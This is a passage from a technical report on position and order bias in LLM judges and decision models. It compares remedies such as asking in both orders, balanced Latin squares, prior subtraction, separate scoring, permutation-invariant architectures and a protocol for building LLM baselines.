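Comparing a model's moves with the solver's doesn't fully solve this problem. In Leduc poker, Mistral's move was within 0.01 payoff units of the best one in 88% of decisions, the same share as Qwen's, although Mistral's choices didn't depend on its cards. Many moves in these games are almost equally good if both players then follow the solver's strategy. Kingston and colleagues recommend reporting the level expected by chance alongside any measure of how consistent a model's actions are with its stated beliefs. The same advice applies to agreement with a best-move baseline.

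For Liar's Dice, the results suggest that Mistral would make a poor baseline. If an agent matched all of Mistral's original bids, reversing Mistral's list of options would cut the agent's match rate to about 8%, with no change in the game or the agent. Qwen would be more stable, but its bids still changed in about a quarter of decisions.

These were exploratory tests of three fairly small models, none designed to reason before answering, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. They may not hold for the same models under other settings either. When the researchers raised the temperature from 0 to 0.2, OLMo stopped repeating one action in Kuhn poker and began to respond to the state of the game. They ran the reversal test only at temperature 0, where OLMo looked unaffected by order because it kept repeating the same action.

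## Tests of methods for removing order bias

Rewording the prompt to reduce order bias takes no extra calls to the model. Many judging prompts already tell the model to ignore the order of the options, but the typed decision models and the agents in the simulated shop still favoured certain positions after such an instruction. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey combined tests of eight models and found that they chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. When the labels were (A) and (B), telling the models to avoid position bias increased their preference for the second option by over 5 percentage points. The same instruction had different effects with other labels.

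Neutral labels such as "ID_123" reduced the preference for the second answer by 4 to 7 points. The original preference was 11 points above an even split, so roughly 4 to 7 points would remain. Padolsey gives no margins of error, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that rewording can't replace changing the order.

### Asking in both orders

Asking about each pair in both orders takes two calls. If the verdicts disagree, the researcher can call the pair a tie, or average each answer's probability of being better across the two orders and pick the answer with the higher average. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. The first method gives a tie, while the second picks A, whose average is 65%.

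*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared these two rules, counting a correct verdict as one point and a tie as half a point. For the small model Llama-3.1-8B, averaging raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench. For GPT-4o, which gave contradictory verdicts much less often, the gains were only 0.3 and 0.4 percentage points.

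Averaging works because a judge that picks different winners in the two orders is often more confident in one order than in the other, and the tie rule discards that information. But turning the average into a firm verdict overstates the judge's confidence. Wang and colleagues measured this by the squared difference between the judge's answer and the correct one, both on a scale from 0 to 1. On RewardBench, Llama's error was 0.240 with ties, 0.265 with firm verdicts and 0.21 to 0.22 when the researchers kept the averages as probabilities. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.25. A baseline should therefore keep the probability unless the task requires a single winner.

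Averaging over both orders can raise accuracy by at most half the share of pairs on which the orders disagree. When both orders give the same verdict, averaging doesn't change it. When they disagree, exactly one verdict is right, so a judge that uses one order at random is already right half the time on those pairs.

Lukassen and colleagues tested averaging on the eight typed decision models:

| Model | Pairs on which the orders disagreed | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, averaged | Change in points (95% interval) |
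|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | 10% | 77.7% | 78.9% | +1.2 (−0.6 to +3.2) |
| Kev 4B | 19% | 64.7% | 64.5% | −0.2 (−3.0 to +2.5) |
| Tev1 4B | 25% | 65.6% | 69.5% | +3.8 (+0.6 to +7.2) |
| Solar Decide | 25% | 66.7% | 69.0% | +2.4 (−0.6 to +5.4) |
| D1 | 13% | 75.2% | 77.3% | +2.2 (−0.3 to +4.7) |
| Perplexity Decider | 8% | 74.9% | 75.2% | +0.2 (−1.6 to +2.1) |
| Clef | 14% | 75.2% | 77.0% | +1.8 (−0.7 to +4.6) |
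| Clef Flash | 19% | 64.9% | 67.2% | +2.3 (−0.5 to +5.0) |

Only Tev1's gain is clearly different from zero. If each model was equally accurate in the two orders, averaging picked the right answer on about two-thirds of the disputed pairs for Tev1 and D1, but only about half for Kev. Averaging removed position bias from Kev's verdicts without making them more accurate.

Averaging doubles the cost, although a typical 2026 LLM judge asked once would still cost about 18 times as much as a typical typed decision model asked twice. A researcher could save money by asking again only when the first answer is uncertain. Across most of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tested, about a quarter of verdicts had a probability below 0.7, and these included three in five of the verdicts that changed. Asking again only about these would raise the cost by about 25%, but would miss the other two in five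 changes.

### Shifts and permutations

Running every possible order of the options and taking a majority vote makes the result independent of order, apart from rerun noise and tied votes. This quickly becomes impractical because k options have k! possible orders, which is 24 for four options and 120 for five. In *Set-LLM*, Egressy and Stühmer (2025) tested only 24 of the 120 orders for questions with five options.

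Cyclic permutation puts each of k options in every position once using only k calls, but it keeps most neighbours together, as in the card-deck experiment. If B directly follows A in the original list, it comes after A in k − 1 of the k lists, so a model that compares each option with the ones before it still doesn't treat A and B equally.

With four options, a different set of four lists avoids this problem:

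ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB.

Each letter still appears once in each place. It also comes directly after every other letter exactly once, and before every other letter in two of the four lists. Experimenters call this a balanced Latin square. One exists for every even number of options k, while an odd k usually requires 2k lists. When k is even, there is little reason to prefer cyclic permutation, which needs just as many lists. A balanced Latin square can't account for every possible effect of the surrounding options, which would take all k! orders.

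### Whether averaging really corrects the bias

Yin and colleagues argue that averaging over orders or randomising them cannot reliably correct position bias. Lukassen and colleagues argue, in effect, that averaging over both orders removes the bias by construction, because each answer appears once in each position. The claims conflict less than they seem to because they concern different goals.

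Balancing the order prevents an option from gaining an advantage across the whole experiment just because it came first more often. This may be enough for a researcher who wants to know which of two chatbots wins more comparisons, even if the judge has a strong position bias.

Yin and colleagues are right that balancing may not recover what the model prefers, since a fragile preference can still look like indifference. Randomising the order gives two job candidates the same chance of being listed in the favoured position, but it doesn't help an individual candidate much, because the position may still decide who gets the job.

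There is a further problem if being first helps one option more than the other. Let being first add d₁ to a's log-odds when a comes first, and d₂ to b's when b comes first. The average of the log-odds for a over the two orders is then

D + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

Suppose the model has no preference (D = 0), but option a gains 2 from coming first and option b gains only 1. Option a then wins 88.1% of the time when it comes first and 26.9% when it comes second. A preference of 0.5 for a, with an equal position bias of 1.5 for both options, would give the same results, so repeating the two prompts could not distinguish the two cases. Position may affect options unequally in practice, since GPT-4o accepted a higher price for a product "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" only when that product came first.

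Repeated sampling at temperature 1, which Yin and colleagues propose, can't separate D from unequal position effects either. At their 600 trials per pair, 200 pairs would take 120,000 calls, compared with 400 for one answer in each order. Three of the seven LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested accept no temperature setting, so they can't be sampled this way. If a model returns its probabilities and doesn't reason first, one call in each order provides the same information as many samples.

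### Subtracting an estimated bias

PriDe, the 2023 method by Zheng, Zhou and colleagues mentioned earlier, avoids reordering every question by estimating the model's prior for each letter. The procedure has three steps:

1. Take a small sample of questions and move the options through all the letters by cyclic permutation.
2. For each letter, average the logarithm of its probability over the shifts. Every option has appeared under every letter, so the content contributes equally to each average, and the differences between the averages come from the prior. Average the resulting priors over the sample.
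3. For all other questions, ask once, divide each letter's probability by its prior and rescale the results to add up to 100%.

For example, suppose the prior is 40% for A and 20% each for B, C and D. On a new question, the model gives A 40%, B 30%, C 20% and D 10%. Dividing by the prior and rescaling gives 25%, 37.5%, 25% and 12.5%, so the answer changes from A to B.

For 1,000 questions with four options each, asking every question under all four cyclic shifts of its options takes 4,000 calls. Estimating the prior from 50 questions shifted this way and asking the other 950 once takes 1,150. However, the method requires access to the model's probabilities, and the prior it estimates combines the effects of an option's position and its label.

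The method's main weakness is that it assumes the same prior for every question. The earlier results for typed decision models imply that Tev1 picked whichever option came second on about 21% of pairs and whichever came first on about 3%, so subtracting a constant could correct many of its verdicts. Perplexity Decider followed each position on about 4% of pairs, so its estimated bias would be close to zero and subtracting it would change almost nothing.

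A constant correction can also make scores less accurate if the bias reverses between good and poor options. Researchers using this method should therefore estimate the prior from options like those in the main experiment, then test the correction on other reordered questions.

### Scoring one option at a time

Scoring each option alone removes order bias because each prompt contains only one option. It also takes fewer calls. Scoring eight products takes eight calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 56. However, similar options often receive the same score.

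Wang and colleagues had judges score answers from 1 to 9. Without reasoning, GPT-4o gave both answers the same score on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so on 35%. The models' probabilities for each score often showed a preference that the single score hid. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. It writes "7" for both, but the mean scores are 7.4 and 6.6. On the tied pairs, comparing the means picked the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

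A finer scale had limited benefit, as GPT-4o's most likely score still produced ties on 20% of pairs when the scale ran from 1 to 99. One reason may be that the model favours round numbers. On MT-Bench, with reasoning, it gave multiples of five an average probability of 3.6% each, compared with 0.2% for adjacent numbers.

Even with mean scores, separate scoring lowers accuracy for some judges but not others. Without reasoning, GPT-4o reached 88.0% on RewardBench when it scored answers separately and 90.5% when it compared them in both orders. Llama reached 79.3% with separate scores, but only 76.8% with its best method of comparing answers. A small judge may not be able to make good use of seeing both answers.

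Separate scoring doesn't remove the effect of the rubric's order. For the open judges that Xu and colleagues tested, changing that order changed the winner on up to 41% of prompts. Padolsey found that clarity scores were about 3.5% lower when clarity was the last criterion than when it came earlier. Asking about each criterion in a separate prompt would prevent this, but scoring eight products on three criteria would then take 24 calls. Separate prompts can also change the scores. One model gave an argument 5 out of 5 for clarity when that was the only criterion and 4 out of 5 when it scored several criteria together.

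Splitting a comparison into criteria does not remove order bias. Lukassen and colleagues asked typed decision models one question for each of six criteria and averaged the results, which cost two to six times as much as asking a single question. In six of the eight models, swapping the answers changed more verdicts than it did with a single question. For Tev1, the share rose from 24% to 31%. The average shift towards the second answer was similar for every criterion, so averaging the results could not cancel it.

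### Reasoning before the verdict

Researchers often ask a judge to explain its reasoning before it answers, hoping for a more careful comparison. Wang and colleagues tested how this affected position bias in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each judge's graded preference in the two orders and calculated the average difference and the average squared difference, which gives large changes more weight.

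For GPT-4o on RewardBench, the average difference was 0.086 with reasoning and 0.087 without. The squared difference was 0.083 with reasoning but only 0.037 without. If 8% of verdicts reversed completely and the rest didn't change, both measures would be 0.08, which is close to the result with reasoning. Without reasoning, the order shifted more preferences by smaller amounts, so reasoning seems to have replaced many small shifts with a few complete reversals.

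A likely cause is that the judge commits to one line of argument. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning concentrated the judge's probability on a narrower range of scores. If the order influences which argument the judge starts with, the judge may give opposite verdicts in the two orders and appear confident in both. This makes averaging less useful, because the probabilities no longer show which verdict was uncertain.

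A method can reduce position bias but also lower agreement with human judgments. When GPT-4o ranked six answers at once on MT-Bench, asking it to compare each pair first reduced the correlation between an answer's position and its rating from 0.056 to 0.033. But the verdicts from those comparisons agreed with people 80.8% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rankings it wrote without comparing pairs first. The study's two judges date from 2024, and it used only one reasoning prompt for each format, so the results may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

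### Long lists

Judges rarely compare more than a few answers, but an agent may have to choose from a hundred search results. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested open models on lists of 5 to 160 options with one correct answer. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models increasingly chose options near the start. They still favored early options when the researchers reversed the numbering, so a preference for low numbers can't explain the bias.

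The researchers also inserted the correct answer at different points in a fixed list of wrong ones. The later the correct answer appeared, the less often Llama-3.1-8B chose it over the wrong answer the model had preferred before. Longer prompts alone did not have the same effect. Adding 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text raised Llama's accuracy by 1.5 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering set, and lowered it by 8.5 points on MIMIC, a set of hospital records.

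Lin and colleagues tried two remedies on Llama. One split the list into small groups, chose a winner from each and then compared the winners. The other combined choices from several shuffled lists and made a final comparison if they disagreed. With 160 options, both raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on HotpotQA and MIMIC. Both also weakened the preference for options early in the list. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy too, but left that preference largely intact.

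Splitting 160 options into groups of ten takes 16 calls in the first round, two in the second and one in the final, or 19 in total, and the model reads 178 options, including repeats. Shuffling the full list ten times takes ten calls before any final comparison, but the model reads 1,600 options. Splitting the list is therefore likely to cost less when each option has a long description.

Splitting the options into groups still leaves room for order bias within each group, and one mistake can eliminate the best option. If the model keeps the best option 95% of the time in each of three rounds, that option wins 86% of the time. Reshuffling the options before each round would at least prevent the same option from repeatedly benefiting from its position. Splitting also changes the task, which matters if the baseline is meant to predict an agent that saw all 160 options at once.

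### Changing the model

All these methods leave the model unchanged. Training could instead teach a judge to give the same verdict in both orders, so that it needs only one call per comparison. *J1* (Whitehouse et al., 2025) takes this approach, using reinforcement learning to reward a judge for consistent verdicts. Consistency can't be the only goal, because a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent. The reward also has to depend on whether the verdict is right, which requires training pairs with a known winner, and near ties in taste or preference don't have one.

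Removing the bias during training matters especially when a judge's verdicts will train other models. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) list position bias among the drawbacks of AI-written feedback in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. They also warn that as a model trains, its answers become less like those its reward model learned from. A judge trained to be consistent on one set of answers could therefore become inconsistent on later ones, so researchers should keep testing it by swapping the order of the answers.

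Set-LLM goes further and makes it impossible for the order of the options to affect the output. Egressy and Stühmer remove the causal mask and the usual position encodings from an ordinary language model. They then restore the word order within each option, numbering the words in every option from the same starting position. If the first word of one option is at position 6, so is the first word of every other option.

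With this numbering alone, the model could not distinguish a person who calls Paris great and London awful from one who says the reverse, because both statements have the same words at the same positions. A second change therefore blocks attention between words in different options. The options can still influence one another indirectly, because each can exchange information with the question. Egressy and Stühmer prove that, with both changes, the output is the same for every order of the options.

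The new design requires further training. The researchers adapted five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on four multiple-choice exams. They report that the adapted models matched or outperformed the originals when the order was random. The advantage was much larger under a stricter measure, which counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested.

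Rounding errors can still make the output depend slightly on the order of the options, so the model must calculate with higher precision, which takes more time. The options can't have labels such as A and B, since these would restore an order, so the researchers removed the numbering from one exam. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which excludes most commercial models. It would not help an agent that opens one product page after another, because the agent's own actions create the order. A bias towards longer answers or familiar brand names would also remain.

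### A protocol for an LLM baseline

No single method removes every order effect, so an experiment should also measure what is left. The following steps suit a comparison between an agent and an LLM baseline on pairs of options:

1. Draw the order separately for the agent and the baseline. If both see the same order, a shared position bias can look like a shared preference. When the baseline judges every pair in both orders, the researcher can compare the agent's choice with both verdicts and average the agreement. This gives the same expected result as independent orders without the risk of an uneven draw.

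2. Record the order, the labels and the place of the chosen option in every trial. Without this record, nobody can calculate the first-pick rate or check whether the better option usually came first. For an agent that searches or receives offers over time, record what it had seen when it chose, and show the baseline the same options.

3. Send identical prompts again, in both orders, to separate rerun noise from the effect of order. Repeating only one order can mislead if the model is less consistent in the other. The agent needs repeated trials too, since its own randomness limits how often any baseline can match it.

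4. Report the results for each order before combining them, because an even split can hide a strong position bias. Report the share of pairs on which the orders disagree, and keep averaged probabilities instead of turning them all into winners. With longer lists, report how often the model chose each place, because a bias towards the middle won't appear in the first-pick rate.

5. Include a reference agent that always picks the first option. It needs no calls, because the recorded order determines its choices. In the earlier example of two models with no preferences, the agent and the baseline agreed 82% of the time when they saw the same order. The reference agent would have agreed with that baseline 90% of the time, so a rule that ignores the options would have predicted the baseline better than the agent did. For a model that favours the second place, the matching reference is an agent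 that always picks the second option.

6. Keep the model version and the prompt's layout fixed, and repeat the test after any change. Moving the same text into separate fields changed 4.5% of the verdicts of the median typed decision model, even though the content and the order stayed the same.

Asking the baseline about 200 pairs, twice in each order, takes 800 calls. At the prices Lukassen and colleagues paid for their comparisons, those calls would cost about $2 with GPT-6.1 Sol, $6 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and less than 20 cents with any of the typed decision models. Repeating the agent's trials may cost far more, since one shopping trip can take many calls. If the budget covers only some of those repeats, they are most useful on pairs where the baseline's verdict changed with the order.
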